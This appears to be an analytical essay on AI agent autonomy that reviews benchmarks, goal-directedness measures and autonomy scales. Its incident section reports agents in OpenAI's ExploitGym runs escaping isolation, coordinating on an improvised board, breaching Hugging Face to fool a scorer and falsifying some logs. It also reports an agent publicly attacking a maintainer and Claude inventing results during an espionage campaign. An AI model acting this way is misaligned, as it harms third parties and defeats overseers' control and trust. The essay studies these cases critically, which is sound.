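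The index also shows that task length is a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Agents' success rates did not fall as the time a person needed went up, so the Center for AI Safety did not calculate a time horizon. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some longer ones in minutes. The claim that "agents can do a week's work" therefore applies only to certain kinds of technical task. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that these projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high automation rate would therefore leave out the work of deciding what to ask for, which the client has already done.

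### Reliability, goals and blame

Agents can no longer be said to succeed only because people wrote their steps. These tests do not refute the weaker claim that most agents in commercial use follow a fixed sequence, because they deliberately leave out the restrictions that a cautious company would add. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they add such restrictions for reliability, and the test results support that reason.

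A 50 percent horizon is of little use to a shop that wants nearly every refund to be right. Before the correction in March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 14.5 hours, but its 80 percent horizon at only about one hour. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

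Success rates on real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the rate at which its agents succeeded without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for running finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from figures like these that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. The tasks and the methods of estimating human time differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap between a working week on METR's tasks and a few hours, at roughly even odds, on OpenAI's is large enough to support much of his complaint. OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months, which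 suggests that the improvement is not confined to benchmarks.

None of these tests measures autonomy of ends, the ability to set one's own final goals. METR, a game designer, a conference author or a freelance client set the goal each time. A higher score would show that an agent was better at reaching such goals, but it would not refute Willison's view that people form their own goals while agents do not. An agent that cheats has changed the means, and one that gives up an ambitious research aim for an easier one has lowered the standard. To show that an agent had adopted a different final goal, a tester would need to find it pursuing that goal even when this lowered its score.

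The tests also have no bearing on who is responsible for what an agent does. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the maker to the product. They also doubt that the industry's recent achievements are as impressive as they sound. Better test results could prove them wrong about that without affecting their argument about responsibility. A company that gives an agent access to a customer's bank account has made the same decision whether the agent solves 8 percent of ARC-AGI-3 or all of it. A high score may even leave the company with less excuse for not foreseeing that the agent would get around a restriction.

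## Incident reports: when agents did what nobody had asked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who worry about AI saw agents organizing an attack nobody had ordered, while skeptics saw a company that built hacking software, left it running and then talked as if the software had acted alone. Much of what each side says is accurate, and separating what OpenAI assigned from what it didn't makes their disagreement easier to see.

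### What OpenAI assigned

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. A typical exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the exercises without the safeguards that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

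Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that each agent was told to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI safety.

Many of the exercises could not be solved that way, though OpenAI had not intended this. Wijk and colleagues estimate the share at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI counts 198 exercises, or 22 percent, that no model has ever solved. Of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another, 93 percent were among these 198.

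OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a note asking for ideas in a software service that all the agents could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got into parts of the company's internal systems and took credentials and private code.

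Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent most of their effort learning how this scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face, though early news reports assumed they were after the answers. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first evening and received full marks.

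The elements of the incident therefore have different origins:

| Element | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The aim of passing the exercises | OpenAI |
| The restriction to one specified flaw | OpenAI's instructions |
| Exercises with no permitted solution | Faults in the benchmark, which OpenAI had not removed |
| Missing safeguards and very large budgets | OpenAI, deliberately |
| Persistence and a habit of working with other agents | Training, partly by design and partly by accident |
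| The message board | Agents, during the run |
| The belief in a scorer that checked their methods | Agents, from their reading of a paper |
| Hugging Face as a target | Agents, during the run |

Some agents also directed others. One with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

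One agent saw what another was doing to Hugging Face, called it malicious in its written reasoning and did not take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. Such restraint was rare. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

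### The case against "rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that OpenAI "just didn't do the basics". She thinks talk of autonomy suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models sound unstoppable. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she also complained that people who say "rogue" cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a model's behavior in training.

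Missed warnings support her view. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) traces them over 64 days, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. On May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were communicating during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. It made repairs and resumed the exercises on July 7, the day before the new board appeared. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, and on July 29 it found one version of the model still running.

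OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare and unexpected combination of events. Nguyen and colleagues warn investigators against this sort of framing, because a company may seem less at fault if the accident looks unprecedented. They want investigators to treat the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards and start with managers' decisions.

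So far the framing has not prevented investigations. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. This is evidence that blame has not yet shifted from the company to its software, although investigators could still accept OpenAI's account.

Khlaaf's argument about engineering is strong, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked autonomy in every sense. Better isolation would have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face whether they were following a script or working out each step themselves. The weak isolation explains why they could get out, but to explain why they went to Hugging Face, we have to look at what they were doing inside.

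Cal Newport, a computer scientist, responded to that in July. Systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get around network restrictions and break into servers, he wrote, so nothing surprising had happened. He also quoted the benchmark's creators, who had found that agents often used a different flaw from the one they were given. OpenAI could therefore have expected its agents to stray from the instructions.

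That is a good argument against calling the agents' abilities a surprise, but it is less convincing about their choice of target. An examiner who asks a locksmith to open one lock expects skill with locks, but would still be startled to find the locksmith in the office next door, reading the marking scheme. Newport was writing before the August reports and, like most people at the time, assumed that the agents were trying to get the solutions.

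He returned to the subject in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, arguing that a model running in a loop for many steps will almost certainly drift away from what its users intended. He first explained the "swarm" as the usual arrangement, in which one loop starts others to handle parts of its task. On September 1 he corrected this, because details from Wijk and colleagues implied that OpenAI had separately started many hundreds of independent loops. He called the messages between unrelated loops the most unexpected part of the incident, so he evidently doesn't think anyone scripted them.

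Salvaggio, who had urged critics to stop insisting that AI doesn't work, took the same approach to this incident. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, argues that OpenAI removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left open a route to the internet. He accepts that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but argues that people made all the decisions that led to the attack and that the word "rogue" hides those decisions.

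The agents could end a run early by submitting an answer. But Salvaggio usefully points out that "1,200 agents" sounds like a crowd when it is really one model run 1,200 times (strictly two models, though one dominated). Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, and these copies were also reading one another's messages. The 700 that joined the attack therefore did not make 700 independent decisions, and the figure is better evidence of the scale of the damage than of how likely a different model would be to do the same.

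OpenAI's findings about training also support Salvaggio. The company had trained its models to persist with difficult tasks and to cooperate through an official messaging tool. During training, some agents also improvised their own channels. In May, one agent that could not reach a file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other training runs rewarded agents for forbidden workarounds. One agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent found an unauthorized way to do so, and training reinforced the behavior because the result was correct. In August, before OpenAI published these details, Willison (2026) suspected that training by reward was the key to what went wrong.

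OpenAI had reinforced leaving notes and looking for workarounds, but it had not specifically rewarded agents for looking for a scorer at Hugging Face. The company is still partly responsible for the behavior because it created the habits behind it.

### Words for what the agents did

Parmy Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* focuses more on how people write about the agents than on the agents themselves. Her main target is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose account of the incident described "civilizations" of agents that conspired, sacrificed themselves for the group and died. He compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Olson notes that neither of the August reports mentions civilizations, and that OpenAI's explanation does not rely on emotions. She writes that a scientist could describe a viral infection in the same heroic style,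 but that would not mean the virus had comrades.

Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when the behavior is hard to understand without it. That justifies some of his words. Someone who supposes that the agents "wanted" to fool a scorer can predict that they would keep working after they had the flags, and they did. But saying "death" instead of "the run ended" doesn't help anyone predict what the agents did here, and it invites readers to imagine that the agents feared it.

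Olson's own article shows how hard the line is to hold. It opens by saying that the agents "deceived their human overseers". Wijk and colleagues found a good deal of written reasoning about fooling automatic checks but only rare and weak signs of an effort to deceive people, so this phrase overstates the evidence too. (Olson counts herself among those who need to watch their language.)

### Why keeping the assigned goal may not be reassuring

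Casey Newton replied to the skeptics in July, after readers told him that the attack was a marketing stunt or that software without intentions was nothing to worry about. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he calls the first idea ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, harmed a partner and failed to notice for days. On the second, he argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models and still not fully control them. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.)

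This contradicts an assumption both sides often make, that any autonomy in the software reduces the company's responsibility. A dog's owner is still responsible for a bite even if the dog chose whom to bite. Newton is less fair when he accuses skeptics in general of using definitions to avoid thinking about the danger. Khlaaf, like Nguyen and colleagues, takes the danger seriously and wants to know who should have prevented it.

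Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, responds to a more careful skeptic, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who had told a reporter that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Häggström agrees that they were still trying to maximize the score OpenAI had asked for, but he objects to people taking comfort from this. In a well-known thought experiment, a very capable AI told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe by turning everything it can reach into paperclips, without ever changing its goal. He argues that if "didn't go rogue" would accurately describe that AI, the phrase gives no reason to relax.

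The incident supports Häggström's account of the mechanism on a small scale, since the agents treated another company's servers as a means to a test score. It is weaker evidence for the catastrophe. Most of the leading agents stopped at about the same moment on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. There is no sign that the agents could have prevented either.

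Venkatesh Rao, in an essay he labels as AI-assisted, describes two opposing views: some commentators see the birth of a machine civilization, while security experts see badly isolated software and exposed passwords. He thinks both go beyond their evidence, since the commentators infer a civilization from planning and the security experts infer an ordinary security failure from the absence of a new goal. His own, more careful assessment is that nobody has shown that the agents invented a final goal, but that they clearly planned and to some degree organized themselves.

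Rao suggests fixing all of OpenAI's security mistakes and then giving many agents a safe place to leave messages while they work on separate hard tasks. If they organize themselves again, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". Khlaaf would then be right about how to prevent the break-in, but not about everything that happened before it.

### No new goal and no script

The agents in the incident could have done things nobody scripted without having a new final goal, because a goal doesn't specify how to reach it.

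This incident is unusually good evidence that the agents were not following a script, because they acted on a mistake. A programmer who writes a sequence of steps builds in her own beliefs about the situation. OpenAI knew what scorer it was using, so nobody there could have written a plan to fool it out of a mistaken belief that this was necessary. That belief arose during the run, and hundreds of agents spent days acting on it.

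It is less clear how much open-ended behavior individual agents showed. An automatic analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 25 were responding at least partly to an assignment from another agent. These agents may have been following steps that another agent wrote. If so, they showed little open-ended behavior of their own, though the steps still did not come from a person.

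The other statement, that the agents had no new final goal, is also less certain than Buckley and Häggström imply. Some agents seem to have put something else ahead of their scores. They ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might give the others useful information. One agent agreed to end its run early for this purpose, though it had a very large budget left.

Its written reasoning suggests a more ordinary explanation. It had concluded that its chances were "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose. Another agent canceled a planned experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its score was too high. Most agents that took such risks may therefore have thought their scores were already lost. Others shared discoveries even though doing so had no clear benefit to them, which fits OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded cooperation.

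Nobody, then, had assigned the agents the motive "help other agents" for these exercises, although OpenAI's training had probably instilled it. The evidence falls well short of showing that the agents set it for themselves as a final goal. But the claim that "they only did what they were told to achieve" omits this motive, and a company that relies on giving each agent a harmless goal should know that training may have given the agent other goals.

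### How far to trust the record

Much of this account depends on Wijk and colleagues, who are candid about its limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and how the behavior arose in training. The investigation therefore cannot confirm or refute Khlaaf's main complaint, and its focus on the agents does not show that they were the main problem.

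OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerns how the research model was trained and used, which a reader would want to know to judge how much of the behavior came from training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt. Outsiders have the investigators' description of what the instructions meant but cannot check the wording.

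The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read and classify them. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from these classifications, as does the finding that 97 of the 100 agents in the sample wanted information about the scorer. In the same sample, 89 were also interested in finding solutions, so the early news reports were not entirely wrong about the motive. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

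The records have gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them, apparently as tests. Overall coverage is still good, since the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in their collection. The size of the board and the order of the main events are therefore fairly well established, but the percentages for motives are rough.

Even with perfect records, the models' motives would be hard to establish. The investigators inferred them from the text that models write before they act, and Newport cites research showing that this text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. He suspects that many of the alarming passages are science fiction clichés from the training data, added as an afterthought. Rao replies that the text can still affect what happens next, because the model reads its own notes and other agents read its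 messages. He proposes changing the text to see whether the behavior changes.

No such experiment exists for this incident, but the agents' actions support some of the reasons they wrote. They had valid flags and did not just submit them, which makes little sense unless something in the system represented the scorer as a threat. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the board, but no action gives that comparable support. The agent would have posted there with or without excitement, so the exclamation is useless as evidence of a feeling.

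### Two cases with a disputed human share

Nobody disputes that the agents, not OpenAI's staff, attacked Hugging Face. In other incidents, the main question is how much of the work a person did.

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's accounts, submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Many readers wondered whether a person had written the post or ordered it.

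The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator said they gave the agent only brief, occasional guidance, did not tell it to write the attack and did not read the attack before it appeared. However, the agent's personality file contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. If this account is true, a person set the agent's temperament, and the agent chose the target, did the research and wrote the text. But the operator had an obvious reason to downplay their role, and an anonymous statement is hard to check. Even if it is unclear how much of the attack was the agent's own work, it is easier to assign blame, because the operator chose to let an aggressive agent publish without supervision.

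In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic claimed that AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, a figure that is disputed, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

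Some security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others confirm the attack, and the group had relied largely on common hacking tools, which people have automated for years. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

Even an accurate figure of 90 percent would not mean that the campaign was 90 percent autonomous, because the figure, like the count of decisions in Claude Code sessions, can give large and small choices equal weight. People selected the victims, built the harness and gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. If they made five decisions and Claude took thousands of small steps, Claude's share of the steps could be far above 90 percent even though people had planned the campaign. The claim is stronger evidence of an increase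 in what one operator can do than of software acting alone.

### How often it happens

Incidents become famous because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often agents act without permission. Tests give a rough estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 14 percent, even if every run was independent. The rate also depends on the models, tasks and safeguards tested, so it can't be applied to a shop's refund agent.

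OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6 percent of them. The others did not necessarily behave well, since many may not have found the board. Agents were more likely to join in when their exercise was harder and when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. If it holds, it supports the skeptics on responsibility, because OpenAI could have greatly reduced the risk with a different set-up. It doesn't support the claim that agents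 only follow scripts, because the instructions only told the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, and left it to work out what that meant for its next step.

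## Measures that could separate the positions

An incident like the attack on Hugging Face shows what agents did in one set of circumstances, but people can argue for months about the reasons. An experiment can settle more if both sides first agree on how a scripted system and an unscripted one would behave, and the situation is then changed so that the predictions differ. Researchers have proposed several measures that might help, though a simple script gets a perfect score on some of them.

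### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A profit-maximizing firm does qualify, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

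In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time, that chance falls to 30 percent, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left once it has learned about the change. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would have done equally well before the change, but it would not switch.

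The method can also distinguish ends from means. The mouse should respond to changes in the ice as well, because they affect where it lands. But if the experimenter delivers the cheese regardless of where the mouse lands, the mouse should stop responding to the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. The method identifies the goal a system pursues but not who chose it, so it can't establish autonomy of ends.

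At the shop, the experimenter would change the refund tool to issue store credit instead of returning money to the customer's card, and update its description and results to match. The customer with the broken lamp has asked for her money back. The rule-based script still calls the tool for every order that meets its conditions, so she gets credit she didn't want. The tool loop might ask her whether credit is acceptable or pass the case to staff. If it does this much more often after the change, its choice of steps depends on what those steps achieve.

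The result would mean little if the tool still reported "refund paid", because a human clerk would not notice the change either. The experimenter should also read the code and the written policy first, since a programmer may have included a rule for store credit. Because a model's output varies, both versions need many runs, along with a harmless change for comparison, such as renaming the tool without changing what it does. If the loop also stops using the renamed tool, it may be reacting to anything unfamiliar.

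Several experiments from 2026 come close to this design, and they suggest that agents adapt unreliably. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested seven models on pairs of command-line tasks, where the second task contained a change that the agent had to discover for itself. The models consistently did worse on the changed tasks, and success on the originals did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes the labels that indicate what tools do. Leading models were good at working out what each tool did when its behavior stayed the same, but struggled when it changed during a session.

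*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of correct tool calls tended to keep calling an old tool after a new one had replaced it, while a model trained by trial and reward sometimes switched to the new tool. A skeptic could reasonably describe the first model as following a script.

Success rates alone can't measure adaptation. The best system in *Δτ-Bench* (2026) completed 42.3 percent of tasks in a large, changing collection of tools, but some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the changes. A fairer test would block the usual route to a solution while leaving another open. A script limited to the usual route would fail every time, so even a modest success rate would count against the claim that the system is scripted.

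### Adaptation in training and during a run

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about systems trained by reward, because the training process adapts to what actions achieve but the finished system generally does not.

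Only adaptation during the run should count when judging whether a system is scripted. If adaptation before the run also counted, the refund script would pass, because its programmer would have written different rules for a different refund tool. Almost anything that people design with care would pass for the same reason.

Adaptation in training still matters for blame because it shows what the developer's process rewarded. OpenAI had reinforced unauthorized workarounds before its agents reached Hugging Face, and a test of the run alone would not detect that. In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of the paper's authors drew a similar distinction between "proper agents" and systems that only inherit agency from evolution, design or training. On this view, humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

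A language model alone doesn't adapt during a run either, because its internal settings stay fixed, and a skeptic could raise this as an objection. But the harness adds each result to the model's input, so the whole system can behave differently after a result shows what a tool does.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation through retained text with adaptation through further training. In one example, agents that kept a record of earlier tasks answered the last task immediately. Agents without a record, and agents given further training instead, always made queries first. The agents with a record had changed their behavior even though their model stayed the same. This change wasn't necessarily an improvement, because an agent that learns to skip familiar exploration may also skip checks that the new task requires.

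### How strongly a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The observer shouldn't assume that the system is perfect at pursuing the goal. For a single decision, the observer therefore predicts that the system will choose option *d* in situation *s* with a probability *q*(*d* | *s*) proportional to exp(*β* × *U*). Here *U* is how well the option serves the goal on average, and *β* represents competence. If *β* is zero, the system chooses at random, and if it is very large, the system nearly always chooses the best option. With *n* options, the score is

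goal-directedness = the maximum over *β* of the average of [log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

The average covers the choices the system actually makes, and for a series of decisions the terms are added together. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction also gives that choice a probability of 80 percent, so the average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

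The refund script would also get the maximum score. An observer who assumes the script's goal is to pay only eligible customers can predict perfectly whether it will pay or pass a case to staff. The measure compares this prediction with a random guess, whereas a skeptic would compare it with a prediction based on the thirty-day rule in the code. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system is more than a script.

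MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A system that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The choice of what to measure also matters a great deal, since any deterministic system can seem perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. An observer also can't calculate the score from logs alone, because this requires trying out different behaviors in the system's environment.

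Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask whether models make full use of the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat as often as it liked. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. If towers of two random blocks averaged 15 centimeters, the simulated towers averaged 18, and the model's actual towers averaged 17, the model would score (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

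Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are now old and ran without an elaborate harness, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

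A script would do well on this measure too. A program that always measures each block ten times, whether or not it has to build a tower, makes full use of its abilities and scores 1. The models' lower scores are evidence against a vendor's claim that they work diligently, but they aren't evidence that the models were following a script. A model that takes fewer measurements when it has more to do is responding to its situation, even if it responds badly.

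More recent research also looks inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, find its way through grids of open squares and walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The model may have learned in training that keys in games are usually worth having, though an observer who saw only those moves might conclude that getting keys was its goal.

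Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position, along with several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with these readings. This is some evidence against the psychological version of projected agency, because a user's beliefs about the model can't create its internal map. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and the researchers tested only one model in a very simple world.

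### Scales of autonomy

Scales of operational autonomy measure something else, namely how much a person still supervises. The psychologists and engineers who study automation have used them for decades, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
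|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs all of the agent's actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for failures, risky actions or required approvals |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these roles to decide how strictly a company should govern its agents, with tighter controls at higher levels. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede more control, but their five levels depend on what the model controls in the program, from nothing at the lowest level to writing and running new code at the highest.

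The two scales can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The shop's rule-based script pays eligible refunds without review and passes the rest to staff, which puts it around level 4 on the scale based on the user's role. It contains no model, so it falls below the lowest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Claude Code writes and runs programs, which puts it at or near the top of their scale. By default, it asks the user for permission before actions such as editing files or running commands, so it is closer to level 2 on the scale based on the user's role.

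People can therefore disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist without disagreeing about any particular product. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, states that such agents are not yet in operation, and one scale it describes reserves full autonomy for a system that can do all tasks without oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* already puts two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at level 5. Because the scales differ, a vendor who advertises "level 5 autonomy" should have to say which one it is using.

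Both scales could be useful to a buyer, but neither measures open-ended behavior directly. The scale based on the user's role measures supervision, so it has a weakness similar to that of the timing method on Moltbook, which favored a script that ran on a timer. Mitchell and colleagues' levels come closer because they show what a design allows the model to choose, but a model running in a loop under a strict written policy may make few of those choices.

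A person's official role can also differ from what they do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the problem of users who stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals. If the shop's clerk approves 400 refunds a day without opening any of them, she is effectively an observer, even though her official role is approver. To detect this, the shop would have to record how long she looks at each case and how often she rejects one.

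### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, challenge the idea that a measure can settle whether a system is an agent. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that judging any of these four conditions first requires a choice, and they call these choices a reference frame.

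The boundary around a person with a stick could include or exclude the stick. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, so an observer needs a rule for excluding trivial goals. Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on whether responding differently to different inputs counts as adaptation. On the source of an action, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their test depends on the variables in the causal model. Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar (2024) likewise write in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

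The result depends on the frame, but people can agree on it once the frame is specified. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and everyone can agree on both. In the refund experiment, the script fails Kenton and colleagues' test if the boundary encloses only the running software, but passes if it also encloses the programmer. The gap between two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 also shows why a tester has to state whether the system is the model alone or the model with its harness.

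Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They discuss choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behavior, and a practical question often makes one frame more sensible than another. For example, someone asking whether the software improvises should leave the programmer out of the frame, but should include the programmer when asking who should pay for a mistake. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. It is still a problem for anyone who insists, without stating a frame, that a product is an agent or could never be one.

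*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether researchers observe behavior or examine a model's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges among several interacting agents. This approach is somewhat closer to that of the sociologists, though they would study people and institutions as well as simulated agents.

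Timaite and Castelle's theory implies a different objection, that all these scales measure flexibility and leave out accountability. The user roles describe only one relationship between a person and a machine. They omit the customer who doesn't get her refund and the manager who decided to stop reviewing refusals. Even if a loop reached level 5 and passed every causal test, that would not establish who owes the customer an explanation.

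This is a good reason not to use an autonomy score to assign responsibility, but such measures can still test the claim that agents follow scripts. The table below covers only the psychological version of projected agency, because no test of the software can refute the radical version.

### Tests for the four claims

Even complete logs may not show whether a clerk's help was useful. A clerk is more likely to step in when a run is going badly, so runs with help may end worse than runs without it even if the help improved them. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes deciding at random, at each suitable point in a run, whether to intervene. The shop could do this with test orders to measure how much the loop depends on its clerk.

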